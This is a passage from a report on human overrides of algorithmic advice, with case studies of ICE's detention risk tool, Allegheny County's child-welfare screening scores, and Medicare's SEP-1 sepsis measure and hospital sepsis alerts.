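On 31 March 2020 Hellerstein ordered the New York office not to apply stricter release practices than it had before 6 June 2017. The order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* reproduces, did not require ICE to restore the old software. ICE appealed but withdrew the appeal that October, and in December the plaintiffs asked the judge to enforce the order.

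The two sides settled in March 2022. Under the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022), ICE admitted no wrongdoing but promised to make individual decisions and not to adopt a blanket refusal of release in New York for three years. Officers had to record their main considerations on a worksheet in every case, whether or not they agreed with the tool. ICE also had to send the plaintiffs' lawyers regular data on the tool's recommendation, whether the officer and the supervisor each agreed with it, and the final decision.

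The settlement left the software unchanged. ICE agreed to tell officers that the tool could recommend only detention or a supervisor's decision, that release and bond were nevertheless always available, and that "The RCA is not the final decisionmaker." If officers had been detaining people because they misunderstood the tool's authority, this instruction should have helped.

Releases stayed rare after the settlement. From then until February 2025, the office released 0.8 percent of people and set bond for 0.4 percent, Newsday reports. From January 2024 to February 2025, it released one person and offered nobody bond, according to the plaintiffs' motion as summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*. The reported detention rate for that period, 99.8 percent, implies roughly 500 decisions.

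Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the officers weren't simply following the Trump administration's policy. The figures fit two explanations. The office may have developed a habit of detention that outlasted the policy, or the tool's advice may have kept its influence despite the instruction. Either way, telling staff they could override the tool, and requiring them to write something in every case, wasn't enough to make them use that freedom.

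In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and that the New York office had not measurably changed its practices. He ordered the agency to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing. The 2022 settlement appears to contain the latest detailed public description of the tool's options, and it left ICE free to change them again.

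## Child abuse hotline workers who were shown wrong risk scores

Like ICE officers, child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool their employer controls, but they often override its advice. Soon after the county introduced the tool, a software fault gave many families the wrong score, so researchers could check whether staff overrode wrong advice more often than right advice.

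### What the tool predicts and who can override it

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, must investigate every report that meets the state's legal definition of child abuse. Its staff decide whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. The tool uses hundreds of facts from county records to score each child from 1 to 20. A high score means a high estimated risk that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The investigators who visit families never see the score, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

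The first version, which the county used until November 2018, also estimated the risk of another report to the hotline. The worker saw one number, the highest score from either model for any child in the family. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a call worker gathered information, judged the danger to the child and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then read the report, looked at the score and made the final decision.

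If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. But staff could close the report if a supervisor approved. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes investigation as the default for these reports rather than an obligation. Staff overrode that default 39 percent of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. The department's 2024 paper cites an earlier study that put the override rate at about a quarter.

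By April 2024 the county's software preselected a decision for some calls. Under the "high-risk protocol", it preselects an investigation if the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16. Under the "low-risk protocol", it preselects the option not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7. The call worker sees the name of the protocol instead of a number. Supervisors can override either default, and Allegheny County DHS reports that they regularly do.

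### Wrong scores as a natural experiment

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied decisions from the tool's first 17 months, when some of its database queries returned zero instead of a higher number or a "yes". The score could therefore leave out part of a family's history, although workers could still find it in the county's records.

The researchers compared the score each worker saw with a score recalculated later from corrected data. The recalculated score only approximates what the worker should have seen, because some records had changed for ordinary reasons. For example, the county might have identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. The recalculated score is also a prediction, so a "correct" score can be wrong about a particular child.

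The fault produced something close to an experiment that would be unethical to run on purpose, giving child protection workers false scores to see how they respond, because families with the same score on the screen had different recalculated scores. If workers had followed only the screen, they would have investigated those families at the same rate.

Hotline workers did not simply follow the wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 percent of the others. The additional investigations seem to have been worthwhile. The county opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations of underscored cases, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations in that range.

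Workers also overrode wrong flags more often than flags in general. They declined to investigate 34 percent of all cases with a "mandatory" flag, but 43 percent of those flagged by mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova with nearly the same title, shows that the second figure is based on few calls. Its full data set covers 10,946 calls after the tool's launch.

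| | Flag appeared | Flag did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Flag should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
| Flag should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

With only 41 wrongly flagged calls, the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence about scores that were too low is much stronger, because the displayed score was too low in 53 percent of calls, too high in 24 percent and correct in only 22 percent. Most of the errors were small.

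The table also shows that the override rule applied to less than a third of the calls it was meant for. Workers investigated calls that should have been flagged at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. Many of the unflagged calls still had fairly high scores, and the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general. Whatever the reason, the requirement for a supervisor's approval can't explain most of the investigations in this group.

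### Did workers notice the errors?

After the launch, workers chose different families to investigate, and their choices moved closer to the tool's recommendations. In the 2020 paper, the share of all cases investigated stayed at around 45 percent, but the share investigated among cases that deserved a flag rose from 58 to 71 percent.

It is less clear that the workers recognised particular scores as wrong. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of a score's error from other facts about the case. Families whose scores were too low tended to be at higher risk than families correctly given the same score. A worker who read the files carefully would therefore have investigated more of these families even if she never suspected a fault. Her decisions would still have protected children, but they wouldn't show that she could tell correct scores from wrong ones.

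The wrongly flagged calls are more worrying than the 43 percent override rate suggests. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with a wrong flag as without one, after adjusting for the recalculated score, the type of allegation and the worker. This result did not meet their strict test for statistical significance. The investigations that followed wrong flags also appeared less likely to lead to services. So workers may have rejected many wrong flags and still investigated some families only because of the flag.

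A randomised experiment in college admissions avoids the problem of a non-random fault. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. This is good evidence that experts can resist arbitrary variation in a score, but officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result. Neither score was known to be wrong, so the experiment can't test whether officers catch errors.

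### The gap between Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone, with a score of 15 or more leading to an investigation. In reports where staff had a choice, the county would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children. Workers using the tool actually investigated 62 and 53 percent, so the gap was 9 percentage points instead of 20.

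The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including identification numbers that mixed up different children, and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations and found a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for workers using it.

Some of the difference between the gaps in that comparison might come from workers investigating fewer families overall. In the corrected data, the tool alone would have investigated 58 percent of all children, while workers investigated 50 percent of Black children and 43 percent of white children. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the tool the same number of investigations as the workers. On that basis, the tool would have investigated 66 percent of calls involving Black children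 and 51 percent of other calls. Workers investigated 62 and 53 percent, so their gap was still smaller.

The workers did this without overriding the tool more often for one race. Fogliato and colleagues found that they responded to changes in the score similarly for both groups but also relied on other facts. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post by some of the researchers, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. She thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant to the child's present situation.

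A smaller racial gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. If the county chose families by lottery, it would have almost no gap, but it would miss many children in danger. In the original data, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, at 51.0 percent versus 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, at 50.4 percent versus 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate. They also doubted that the measure was fair to workers, who were trying to decide whether a child needed help now, not to predict a removal within two years.

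In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use it that way. Two of the three helped to build the tool. They compared decisions before and after its launch and found that it narrowed the racial gap in investigations, which had been about 11 percentage points, by 3.3 points. The effect was concentrated among high-risk reports, where investigation was usually the default. They also estimate that the county made fewer needless investigations and missed fewer children who later had to leave home, among both Black and white children.

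Fogliato and colleagues, by contrast, found a 9-point gap both before and after the launch. Their data end in 2017, while Rittenhouse and colleagues' data run to 2020 and include the tool's second version, so the later rules may explain some of the disagreement.

Workers may offset racial differences in the scores even as a default offsets racial differences in the workers' judgement. Before the tool, workers investigated high-risk Black children more often than high-risk white children. A default that sends nearly all high-risk families for investigation would close that gap, partly by investigating more white families. Some of the extra investigations may not be needed. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that the second version led to many more investigations under the high-risk protocol, but the share of investigated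 children whom the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. The share also fell for abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, so other policy changes may have contributed.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a Colorado county, which Allegheny's department identifies as Larimer. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to a group with scores or a group without them. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided together whether to investigate. Teams could look up the scores in the first group, but no score triggered a default, and managers did not punish anyone for ignoring one. According to their notes, teams looked at the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

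The researchers used hospital records to measure harm because child protection records mostly reflect the agency's own decisions. Injury-related hospital visits fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. A combined index of injuries, substance exposure and other possible signs of maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and the evidence for this drop was slightly stronger. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse on this index than other children. The researchers found no clear effect on removals or on repeat reports to the hotline, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

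The improvement did not come from following the scores. Teams investigated about 30 percent of families with or without the tool, and they were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring families than low-scoring ones. If the county had treated high scores as advice to investigate, the override rate would have been roughly 70 percent, and almost the same whether or not teams had the tool. A manager who saw that rate would probably have concluded that the teams were ignoring the scores.

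Yet the teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate when they had access to the score. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm. Investigators, who had not seen the scores, also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent.

The teams' notes suggest an explanation. The score summarised a family's past involvement with child protection but left out the new allegation. When teams had the score, they wrote more about who lived with or had custody of the child, and about what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together old records, so they could concentrate on the current problem. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number would have had some of the same effect.

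Other workers may follow a score more closely. In a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* found that showing supervisors a score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others. Later maltreatment reports also fell for the highest-risk children. A tool can therefore help whether or not people move towards its scores.

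### What allowed workers to correct the tool

Allegheny's workers could check the tool's scores against information that the fault had not affected. They had the caller's account and direct access to the county's records, including the history that the tool had misread. Many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well, because they might never have practised reading a file without a score.

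Considering the case before seeing the score probably helped. Call workers had to form a view before they ran the tool, and the Colorado teams heard the whole allegation before looking up a score. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, most of whom did worse than the algorithm, got the scores and the facts in the same report.

Allegheny's workers had no explanation of the scores, and it is unclear whether one would have helped. A list of the facts behind a score might have shown workers that history was missing, but it might also have persuaded them that they no longer needed to read the original records. Allegheny County DHS reports that some workers reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it calculated scores.

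Staff also had the authority to disagree with the tool. They needed no special permission to open an investigation it had not advised, so the rule did not discourage them from correcting a score that was too low. Closing a flagged report did require a supervisor's approval, but this may have been a smaller obstacle than it sounds, since supervisors made the final decision on other reports anyway. Still, according to the department, some workers later told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

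### Would a stricter rule have done harm?

If the county had banned overrides of the "mandatory" flag, staff could not have corrected perhaps 18 of the 41 wrongly flagged calls, and they would have had to investigate about 200 to 300 correctly flagged calls that they chose to close. Nobody knows how many of those families needed an investigation. A correct flag means only that the tool calculated the risk properly, and even in Colorado, a child with the top score had a 48 percent predicted chance of removal from home.

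Grimon and Mills used their trial to estimate the effect of mandatory investigations. When teams worked without the tool, the top-scoring children they did not investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory investigation might well have helped them. When teams had the tool, the figure was only 0.1, so there was much less harm left for a mandate to prevent, and each extra visit would have taken staff time and intruded on a family. The researchers also modelled letting the tool choose which 30 percent of families to investigate. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, it did no better than the teams using it, but the difference was too uncertain to show that the teams were better.

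A strict rule against investigating low-scoring families would probably have done more harm in Allegheny. The fault mostly made scores too low, and workers still investigated around 30 percent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores. Many of those families should have had higher scores. The low-risk protocol did not exist in this form when the fault occurred. If the fault recurred under it, the software would preselect "no investigation" for some of these families, and a worker who saw only the words "low-risk protocol" would not know whether the score was 1 or 12.

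## Medicare's sepsis treatment measure

Sepsis occurs when the immune system overreacts to an infection, which can damage tissues and make organs fail. More than 1.7 million Americans are treated for it each year and an estimated 250,000 die, according to CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*. Since 2015 Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has had hospitals report whether they give sepsis patients a fixed set of tests and treatments within a few hours. The measure is called SEP-1, and doctors call the set of steps a "bundle".

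SEP-1 is a written protocol, not an AI system, and hospital staff check patients' records against it after treatment. But it works much like an algorithm with a deference rule. Fixed cut-offs turn a few measurements into an instruction, the doctor may know something the protocol leaves out, and Medicare pays hospitals partly according to how often they comply. Researchers can also observe whether a patient survived whatever the doctor decided, whereas they can't observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

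### The steps and the scoring

The measure applies to a patient once the record shows a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation (such as fever or a fast heartbeat) and a failing organ, all within six hours. The clock starts when the last of these appears. In septic shock, the more dangerous form, blood pressure stays low despite fluids, or the blood contains a lot of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025) describe the main steps in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*.

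| Patients | What the hospital must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with severe sepsis | Measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics | 3 hours |
| Lactate above 2 | Measure lactate again | 6 hours |
| Low blood pressure, or lactate of 4 or more | Give 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight | 3 hours |
| Septic shock | Record a second check of circulation or fluid levels, and give drugs to raise blood pressure if it stays low | 6 hours |

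A hospital that misses one step fails the whole case, and the reviewer can stop at the first failure. Suppose staff complete each step 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. A patient who needs four steps would get all of them 66 percent of the time, but a patient in shock who needs seven would get all of them only 48 percent of the time. The sickest patients would have the lowest compliance rate even if staff were equally careful with everyone.

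A case can fail the measure because a doctor decided against a step, but also because a nurse struggled to find a vein or gave the fluid without recording it. Only the first is an override. National compliance was about 60 percent in 2023, but the other 40 percent doesn't measure how often doctors disagreed with the protocol.

Paperwork can also change the compliance rate. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a teaching hospital with 57 percent compliance and a target of 69 percent. When standard electronic orders and monthly education sheets didn't raise compliance to the target, the hospital required staff to fill in a paper "Sepsis Sheet". A form like this may remind staff to treat patients sooner, or it may only improve the record of the same treatment.

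The fluid step leaves the most explicit room for clinical judgement. It requires 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kilograms, which a doctor may fear will overload a weak heart or failing kidneys. At first, Quality Reporting Center (2015), a Medicare contractor, told hospitals that even patients with severe heart failure had to receive the full volume. From January 2022 Medicare accepted a smaller volume if the clinician documented a reason (ICD10monitor, *Important Update*). If a patient refuses the fluid, Medicare excludes the case from the measure. According to slides from Quality Reporting Center (2024), the smaller volume and the reason must appear together in one note or order, and acceptable reasons include heart failure, kidney failure and blood pressure that has already recovered.

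After the 2022 change, doctors could pass the fluid step either by giving the required volume or by recording why they gave less. A doctor who gave one litre because the patient had heart failure, and recorded that reason, would have failed the step in 2021 but could pass it in 2022. So a hospital's compliance rate could have risen in 2022 without any change in how it treated patients.

### From reporting to payment

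Hospitals began reporting SEP-1 results in October 2015. For years they risked money only if they failed to report, however low their compliance was. A hospital that doesn't submit the required quality data loses a quarter of its annual payment increase.

In August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced that it would start paying for performance on the sepsis measure. Results counted from 2024 and affected payments from fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025 (Wisconsin Hospital Association, *Current and Proposed CMS Quality Measures for Reporting in 2025 through 2029*, 2025).

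The money comes from the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, which withholds 2 percent of hospitals' base payments for inpatient stays and redistributes all of it according to their scores, as CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital Prospective* (2026) explains. HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff, puts the pool for fiscal year 2027 at about $1.9 billion in its *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026).

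SEP-1 is one of six safety measures in the score, and safety is one of four categories. If the categories had equal weight, and so did the measures within each, SEP-1 would make up about 4 percent of the total. Medicare would withhold $2 million from a hospital with $100 million in base payments, and roughly $83,000 of that would depend on SEP-1.

The hospital pays the penalty rather than the doctor, whether or not the patient recovers. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the outcome, it is more like having to write an explanation than like the blame a judge faces when a release goes wrong. A doctor whose managers care about the score has a reason to follow the protocol even when she is certain that a patient doesn't need one of the steps. But the penalty is small, so its effect on doctors probably depends on how hard managers press them.

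### Harder cases and more deaths

Rhee and colleagues studied 590 patients who arrived at the emergency departments of four American teaching hospitals between 2019 and 2022. Clinicians read the full medical records to find difficulties that billing codes and standard data fields tend to miss. Care met every SEP-1 requirement for 335 patients and missed at least one for 255. The most common failure was giving too little fluid within three hours, which occurred in 31 percent of the noncompliant cases. Another 20 percent lacked the repeat lactate test, and only 16.5 percent failed because of late antibiotics. Three of the four hospitals supplied cases from before the 2022 change to the fluid rule, so some of the noncompliant cases might pass today.

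The two groups of patients were different from the start.

| | Compliant care | Noncompliant care |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 47% | 56% |
| Heavy burden of other illnesses | 30% | 39% |
| Septic shock | 32% | 42% |
| No reported fever, chills or shaking | 36% | 53% |
| Impaired mental state | 28% | 36% |
| Doctors first suspected something other than infection | 10% | 17% |
| Needed a bedside procedure, such as a breathing tube | 12% | 22% |
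| Died in hospital | 12% | 16% |

These problems could both slow treatment and raise the risk of death. A confused patient can't describe her symptoms. A patient with heart failure and an infection needs treatment for both, and large amounts of fluid may harm the heart.

Rhee and colleagues measured the link between compliance and death with an odds ratio, where a figure below 1 means lower odds of death with compliant care. Their first figure was 0.60, which looks like a large benefit. (The raw death rates give about 0.71. The first figure is probably lower because the researchers' model also allowed for differences between the hospitals.) Adjusting for age and other illnesses raised the ratio to 0.71, and adding the source of infection didn't change it. Adding the severity of the illness raised it to 0.86, and adding the details that made cases complicated raised it to 1.08, which shows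 no sign of a benefit.

Suppose, for example, that compliance has no effect on survival, but that staff find it harder to comply when a case is complex.

| 1,000 patients | Compliant care | Deaths | Noncompliant care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 simple cases, 5% die | 420 | 21 | 180 | 9 |
| 400 complex cases, 25% die | 160 | 40 | 240 | 60 |
| Total | 580 | 61 (10.5%) | 420 | 69 (16.4%) |

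Within each type of case, patients die at the same rate whether or not clinicians follow the protocol. But a manager who saw only the totals could conclude that departures from the protocol had killed about 25 people.

The study doesn't prove that compliance is useless. Only 81 patients died, and the final estimate is compatible with anything from a 39 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 91 percent increase. Among patients in septic shock, the odds ratio barely changed with adjustment, from 0.52 to 0.53. That would be a big benefit if real, but it could be chance, and Rhee and colleagues think their findings apply mainly to patients without shock. Even if there was no difference on average, some departures could have helped patients and others hurt them.

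Adjustment can also go too far. If slow treatment caused some patients to need a breathing tube, counting the tube as a sign of a difficult case would hide part of the harm done by the delay.

### Seventeen other studies

*The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 observational studies and found no randomised trials. Twelve compared patients whose care complied with the bundle to patients whose care didn't. Five of those twelve found lower mortality with compliance in at least some patients, and seven found no benefit. The reviewers judged that none of the 17 studies had a low risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as low.

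They considered a CMS-led study by Townsend and colleagues the most compelling evidence in favour of SEP-1. It covered Medicare patients at 3,241 hospitals. About 22 percent of those with compliant care died within 30 days, compared with 30 percent of the others. Matching patients with similar records reduced the gap to 5.7 percentage points, and stricter matching reduced it to 4.1. Even the smaller gap would mean about one fewer death for every 25 patients.

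But even after matching, patients whose care didn't comply were much more likely to be in shock. Among patients in shock, those who received the full six-hour bundle died about as often as those who didn't (38 versus 35 percent). Ford and colleagues think this suggests that the main result still partly reflects how ill the patients were. Townsend's team had argued that the analysis didn't need to adjust for vague symptoms, because the clock starts only after a doctor records a suspected infection. Ford and colleagues reply that reviewers disagree about when the clock started in almost two-thirds of cases.

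The other five studies compared death rates before and after SEP-1 began. This is a better test in one respect, because a hospital's mix of easy and hard cases is unlikely to change much from year to year. One of the five found fewer deaths, but it did not account for the existing trend, and the hospital had started its own sepsis improvement programme at the same time. Two others accounted for earlier trends, one at 11 hospitals and the other at 114, and neither found a change. At the 11 hospitals, 4.0 percent of patients died in late 2017, compared with the 3.9 percent expected without SEP-1.

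Rhee and colleagues cite research linking the start of SEP-1 to more lactate tests, more large fluid infusions and more use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria and can encourage resistance if doctors overuse them. Doctors seem to have followed the protocol more closely, with no clear gain in survival.

### New York and the case for a protocol

The best evidence for compulsory sepsis care comes from New York. In 2013 the state began requiring hospitals to adopt protocols for recognising and treating sepsis and to report their results. Supporters call the rules Rory's Regulations, after Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old who died of sepsis in 2012.

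*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis* (Kahn et al., 2019) compared New York with four states that did not mandate sepsis protocols. Death rates fell in all five states, but New York's ended up about 3 percentage points lower than expected from the trend in the other four. Because the comparison covers all adults with sepsis, it doesn't depend on which patients received compliant care.

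This result suggests that a mandate can save lives, but it doesn't apply directly to SEP-1. New York let hospitals write their own protocols and gave them six hours rather than three to deliver the fluid. Ford and colleagues left the New York studies out of their review because of this timing difference. The benefit may also have come mainly from training and closer attention to sepsis, which a different rule could have encouraged equally well.

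*Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour et al., 2017) found that the longer New York hospitals took to complete the bundle, the more likely patients were to die. Ford and colleagues object that the study excluded patients who never got the full bundle, so it had no true control group. The study also found that later antibiotics were associated with higher mortality, but later completion of the fluid infusion was not. If that is right, an all-or-nothing score counts a dangerous failure the same as a fairly harmless one, and the harmless kind may be more common.

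Sepsis Alliance, an American charity, defends SEP-1 by arguing that a standard procedure with a documented way to make exceptions gives the best care to the most people. It points out that doctors can give less fluid than the measure calls for if they record their reasoning. Since at least 2022, that has been a fair answer to the claim that SEP-1 forces fluid on everyone. It is less helpful when a patient's diagnosis is uncertain, because the doctor may not yet know what needs explaining.

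### Judging hospitals by their patients' survival

Medicare could instead measure whether patients survive and leave the choice of treatment to doctors. In October 2023, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other professional organisations recommended that Medicare replace SEP-1 with outcome measures. In late 2025, three new sepsis measures were open for public comment. One would score how well a hospital organises its sepsis programme, another would count patients who return to hospital within 30 days, and the third would compare the number of deaths with the number expected.

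The last measure, described in CDC's *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)*, divides the number of sepsis patients who die in hospital or leave for hospice care by the number that a statistical model predicts. A hospital with 60 such patients and a prediction of 50 would have a ratio of 1.2. Doctors could depart from any treatment step without hurting this score, as long as their patients did well.

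But the CDC's model, which predicts deaths from age, other illnesses, blood pressure and laboratory results, doesn't include whether a patient arrived with vague symptoms, so a hospital that sees many such patients could look worse than it is. Adjusting for details like this helped erase the apparent benefit of compliance in Rhee and colleagues' study. In *SHM Submits Comments on Medicare Program; Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment Systems* (2026), the Society of Hospital Medicine supports moving from SEP-1 to outcomes, but asks for proof that the ratio can distinguish good care from easier cases and won't shift when hospitals change how they code illnesses. Other commenters feared that hospitals would discourage hospice care because it counts the same as a death.

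In January 2026, a committee that reviews measures for CMS voted on the mortality ratio. According to HFMA, 81 percent supported it for the reporting programme, but only 57 percent supported it for the payment programme, too few for a consensus. Sepsis Alliance (2025) backs all three new measures but wants to keep SEP-1 alongside them, because outcomes depend on what happens in the first few hours. A hospital with a poor mortality ratio would still need to find out which part of its care was failing, and a record of late antibiotics could help.

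In its final rule of 31 July 2026, CMS kept SEP-1 in both the reporting and the payment programmes for now, although many commenters had called it outdated. The rule adopted only one of the three new measures, the readmissions measure, which will affect payments from fiscal year 2030 after two years of confidential reports. CMS invited comments on the mortality ratio but did not commit to using it.

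### When doctors depart from other guidelines

Research on medication guidelines gives conflicting impressions of doctors' departures from them. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) studied atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Blood thinners reduce that risk but can cause serious bleeding, so guidelines use a points score to identify the patients who should take them. The researchers searched doctors' notes for mentions of the guidelines to work out when each doctor had started using them. After that, doctors followed the advice more often, but still far from always.

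To find out whether the remaining departures reflected better knowledge of the patient, Abaluck and colleagues used eight randomised trials to estimate which kinds of patients gained most from blood thinners. Most departures didn't match these differences in benefit. The researchers estimated that stricter adherence could prevent 24 percent more strokes.

The trials assigned treatment at random, so harder cases couldn't distort the estimated benefits as they can in studies of SEP-1. But the estimates account only for characteristics the trials recorded. A doctor might also have known that a patient often fell or wouldn't take the pills reliably. Such knowledge could justify some departures, though it would have to be very common to justify most of them.

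*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* by Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), the study of doctors' families that Angelova and colleagues cite, used Swedish records to examine 63 medication guidelines. Patients with no doctor in the family followed the guidelines 54.4 percent of the time. The rate was 3.8 percentage points lower among otherwise similar patients who were doctors or doctors' close relatives. If people departed from guidelines mainly because they didn't understand them, doctors and their relatives should have followed them more often.

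The comparison measures adherence, not health, so it doesn't show whether the doctors' families were right. They may have known that a drug would do little for them, or they may have been overconfident. The result is also compatible with Abaluck and colleagues' finding, because people can knowingly depart from a guideline and still be wrong in most cases. Swedish doctors choosing for their own families have different reasons to depart from advice than American doctors treating strangers.

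In the stroke study, researchers could judge departures because randomised trials had already measured the drugs' effects. Ford and colleagues found no such trial of the SEP-1 bundle as a whole, so nobody can yet judge doctors' departures from it in the same way.

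## Hospital alerts that staff must act on or override

Hospitals score SEP-1 from patients' records after treatment ends. Many also use software that alerts staff during treatment, for example when a patient may have sepsis or a prescription may be dangerous. Hospital programs that give staff alerts, scores or advice about a patient are called clinical decision support systems. Staff override most medication alerts, and researchers have often checked those overrides against patients' charts. Such checks are much harder to do for bail decisions.

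### From patient data to a required response

Brooks (2024), in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, describes Composer, a sepsis tool that UC San Diego Health uses in its emergency departments. When a patient arrives, the software begins to monitor more than 150 variables, including laboratory results, trends in vital signs, medical history and current medications. From these it estimates the patient's risk of sepsis, and it updates the estimate as new results come in. If the risk crosses a set threshold, the patient's nurse gets a message and a small blue cross appears in the record for the doctor to see. The nurse then decides whether to alert the doctor directly, which may be unnecessary if the doctor is already testing for sepsis or the symptoms have another likely cause.

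Monitoring trends can reveal a problem that single measurements would miss. In an interview (Hagland 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*), Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives the example of a patient whose heart rate rises over six hours from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125. An ordinary alarm might sound only at 125, but a model could connect the earlier rise with a borderline fever and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

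The last step is the response the hospital expects, which could leave nurses at two hospitals with identical software with very different amounts of discretion. At UC San Diego, the message prompts the nurse to consider sepsis but doesn't commit anyone to treatment. At other hospitals, a protocol may call for blood tests or fluids after an alert, and Medicare's payments for following the sepsis bundle give managers a reason to want those steps done quickly.

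### Two nurses who disagreed with an alert

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm hadn't accounted for her patient's leukaemia. She told The Wall Street Journal that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol anyway. She would have needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and she said she could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of the newspaper's 2023 report.

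UC Davis gave the newspaper a different account of its rules. It said it recommended the steps after a sepsis alert but did not require them, and that it would discipline a nurse for an override only if the decision was "blatantly against standards of care." It also said a nurse who strongly disagreed should use her clinical judgement and contact the doctor.

In both accounts, a nurse who wants to skip the blood test calls a doctor, but the accounts differ on whether she is asking for permission. The exception for blatant violations is also consistent with Beebe's fear of discipline, because a nurse can't know in advance whether her managers would call a missed case of sepsis a blatant violation. She may therefore act as if she faced a deviation penalty even if the hospital has never punished anyone for an override.

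The alert may have been reasonable despite the negative test. Leukaemia can distort the blood counts that doctors use to recognise infection, but it also makes serious infections more likely. Whether or not the alert was reasonable, Beebe did what it called for, so her response would count as agreement in an override rate.

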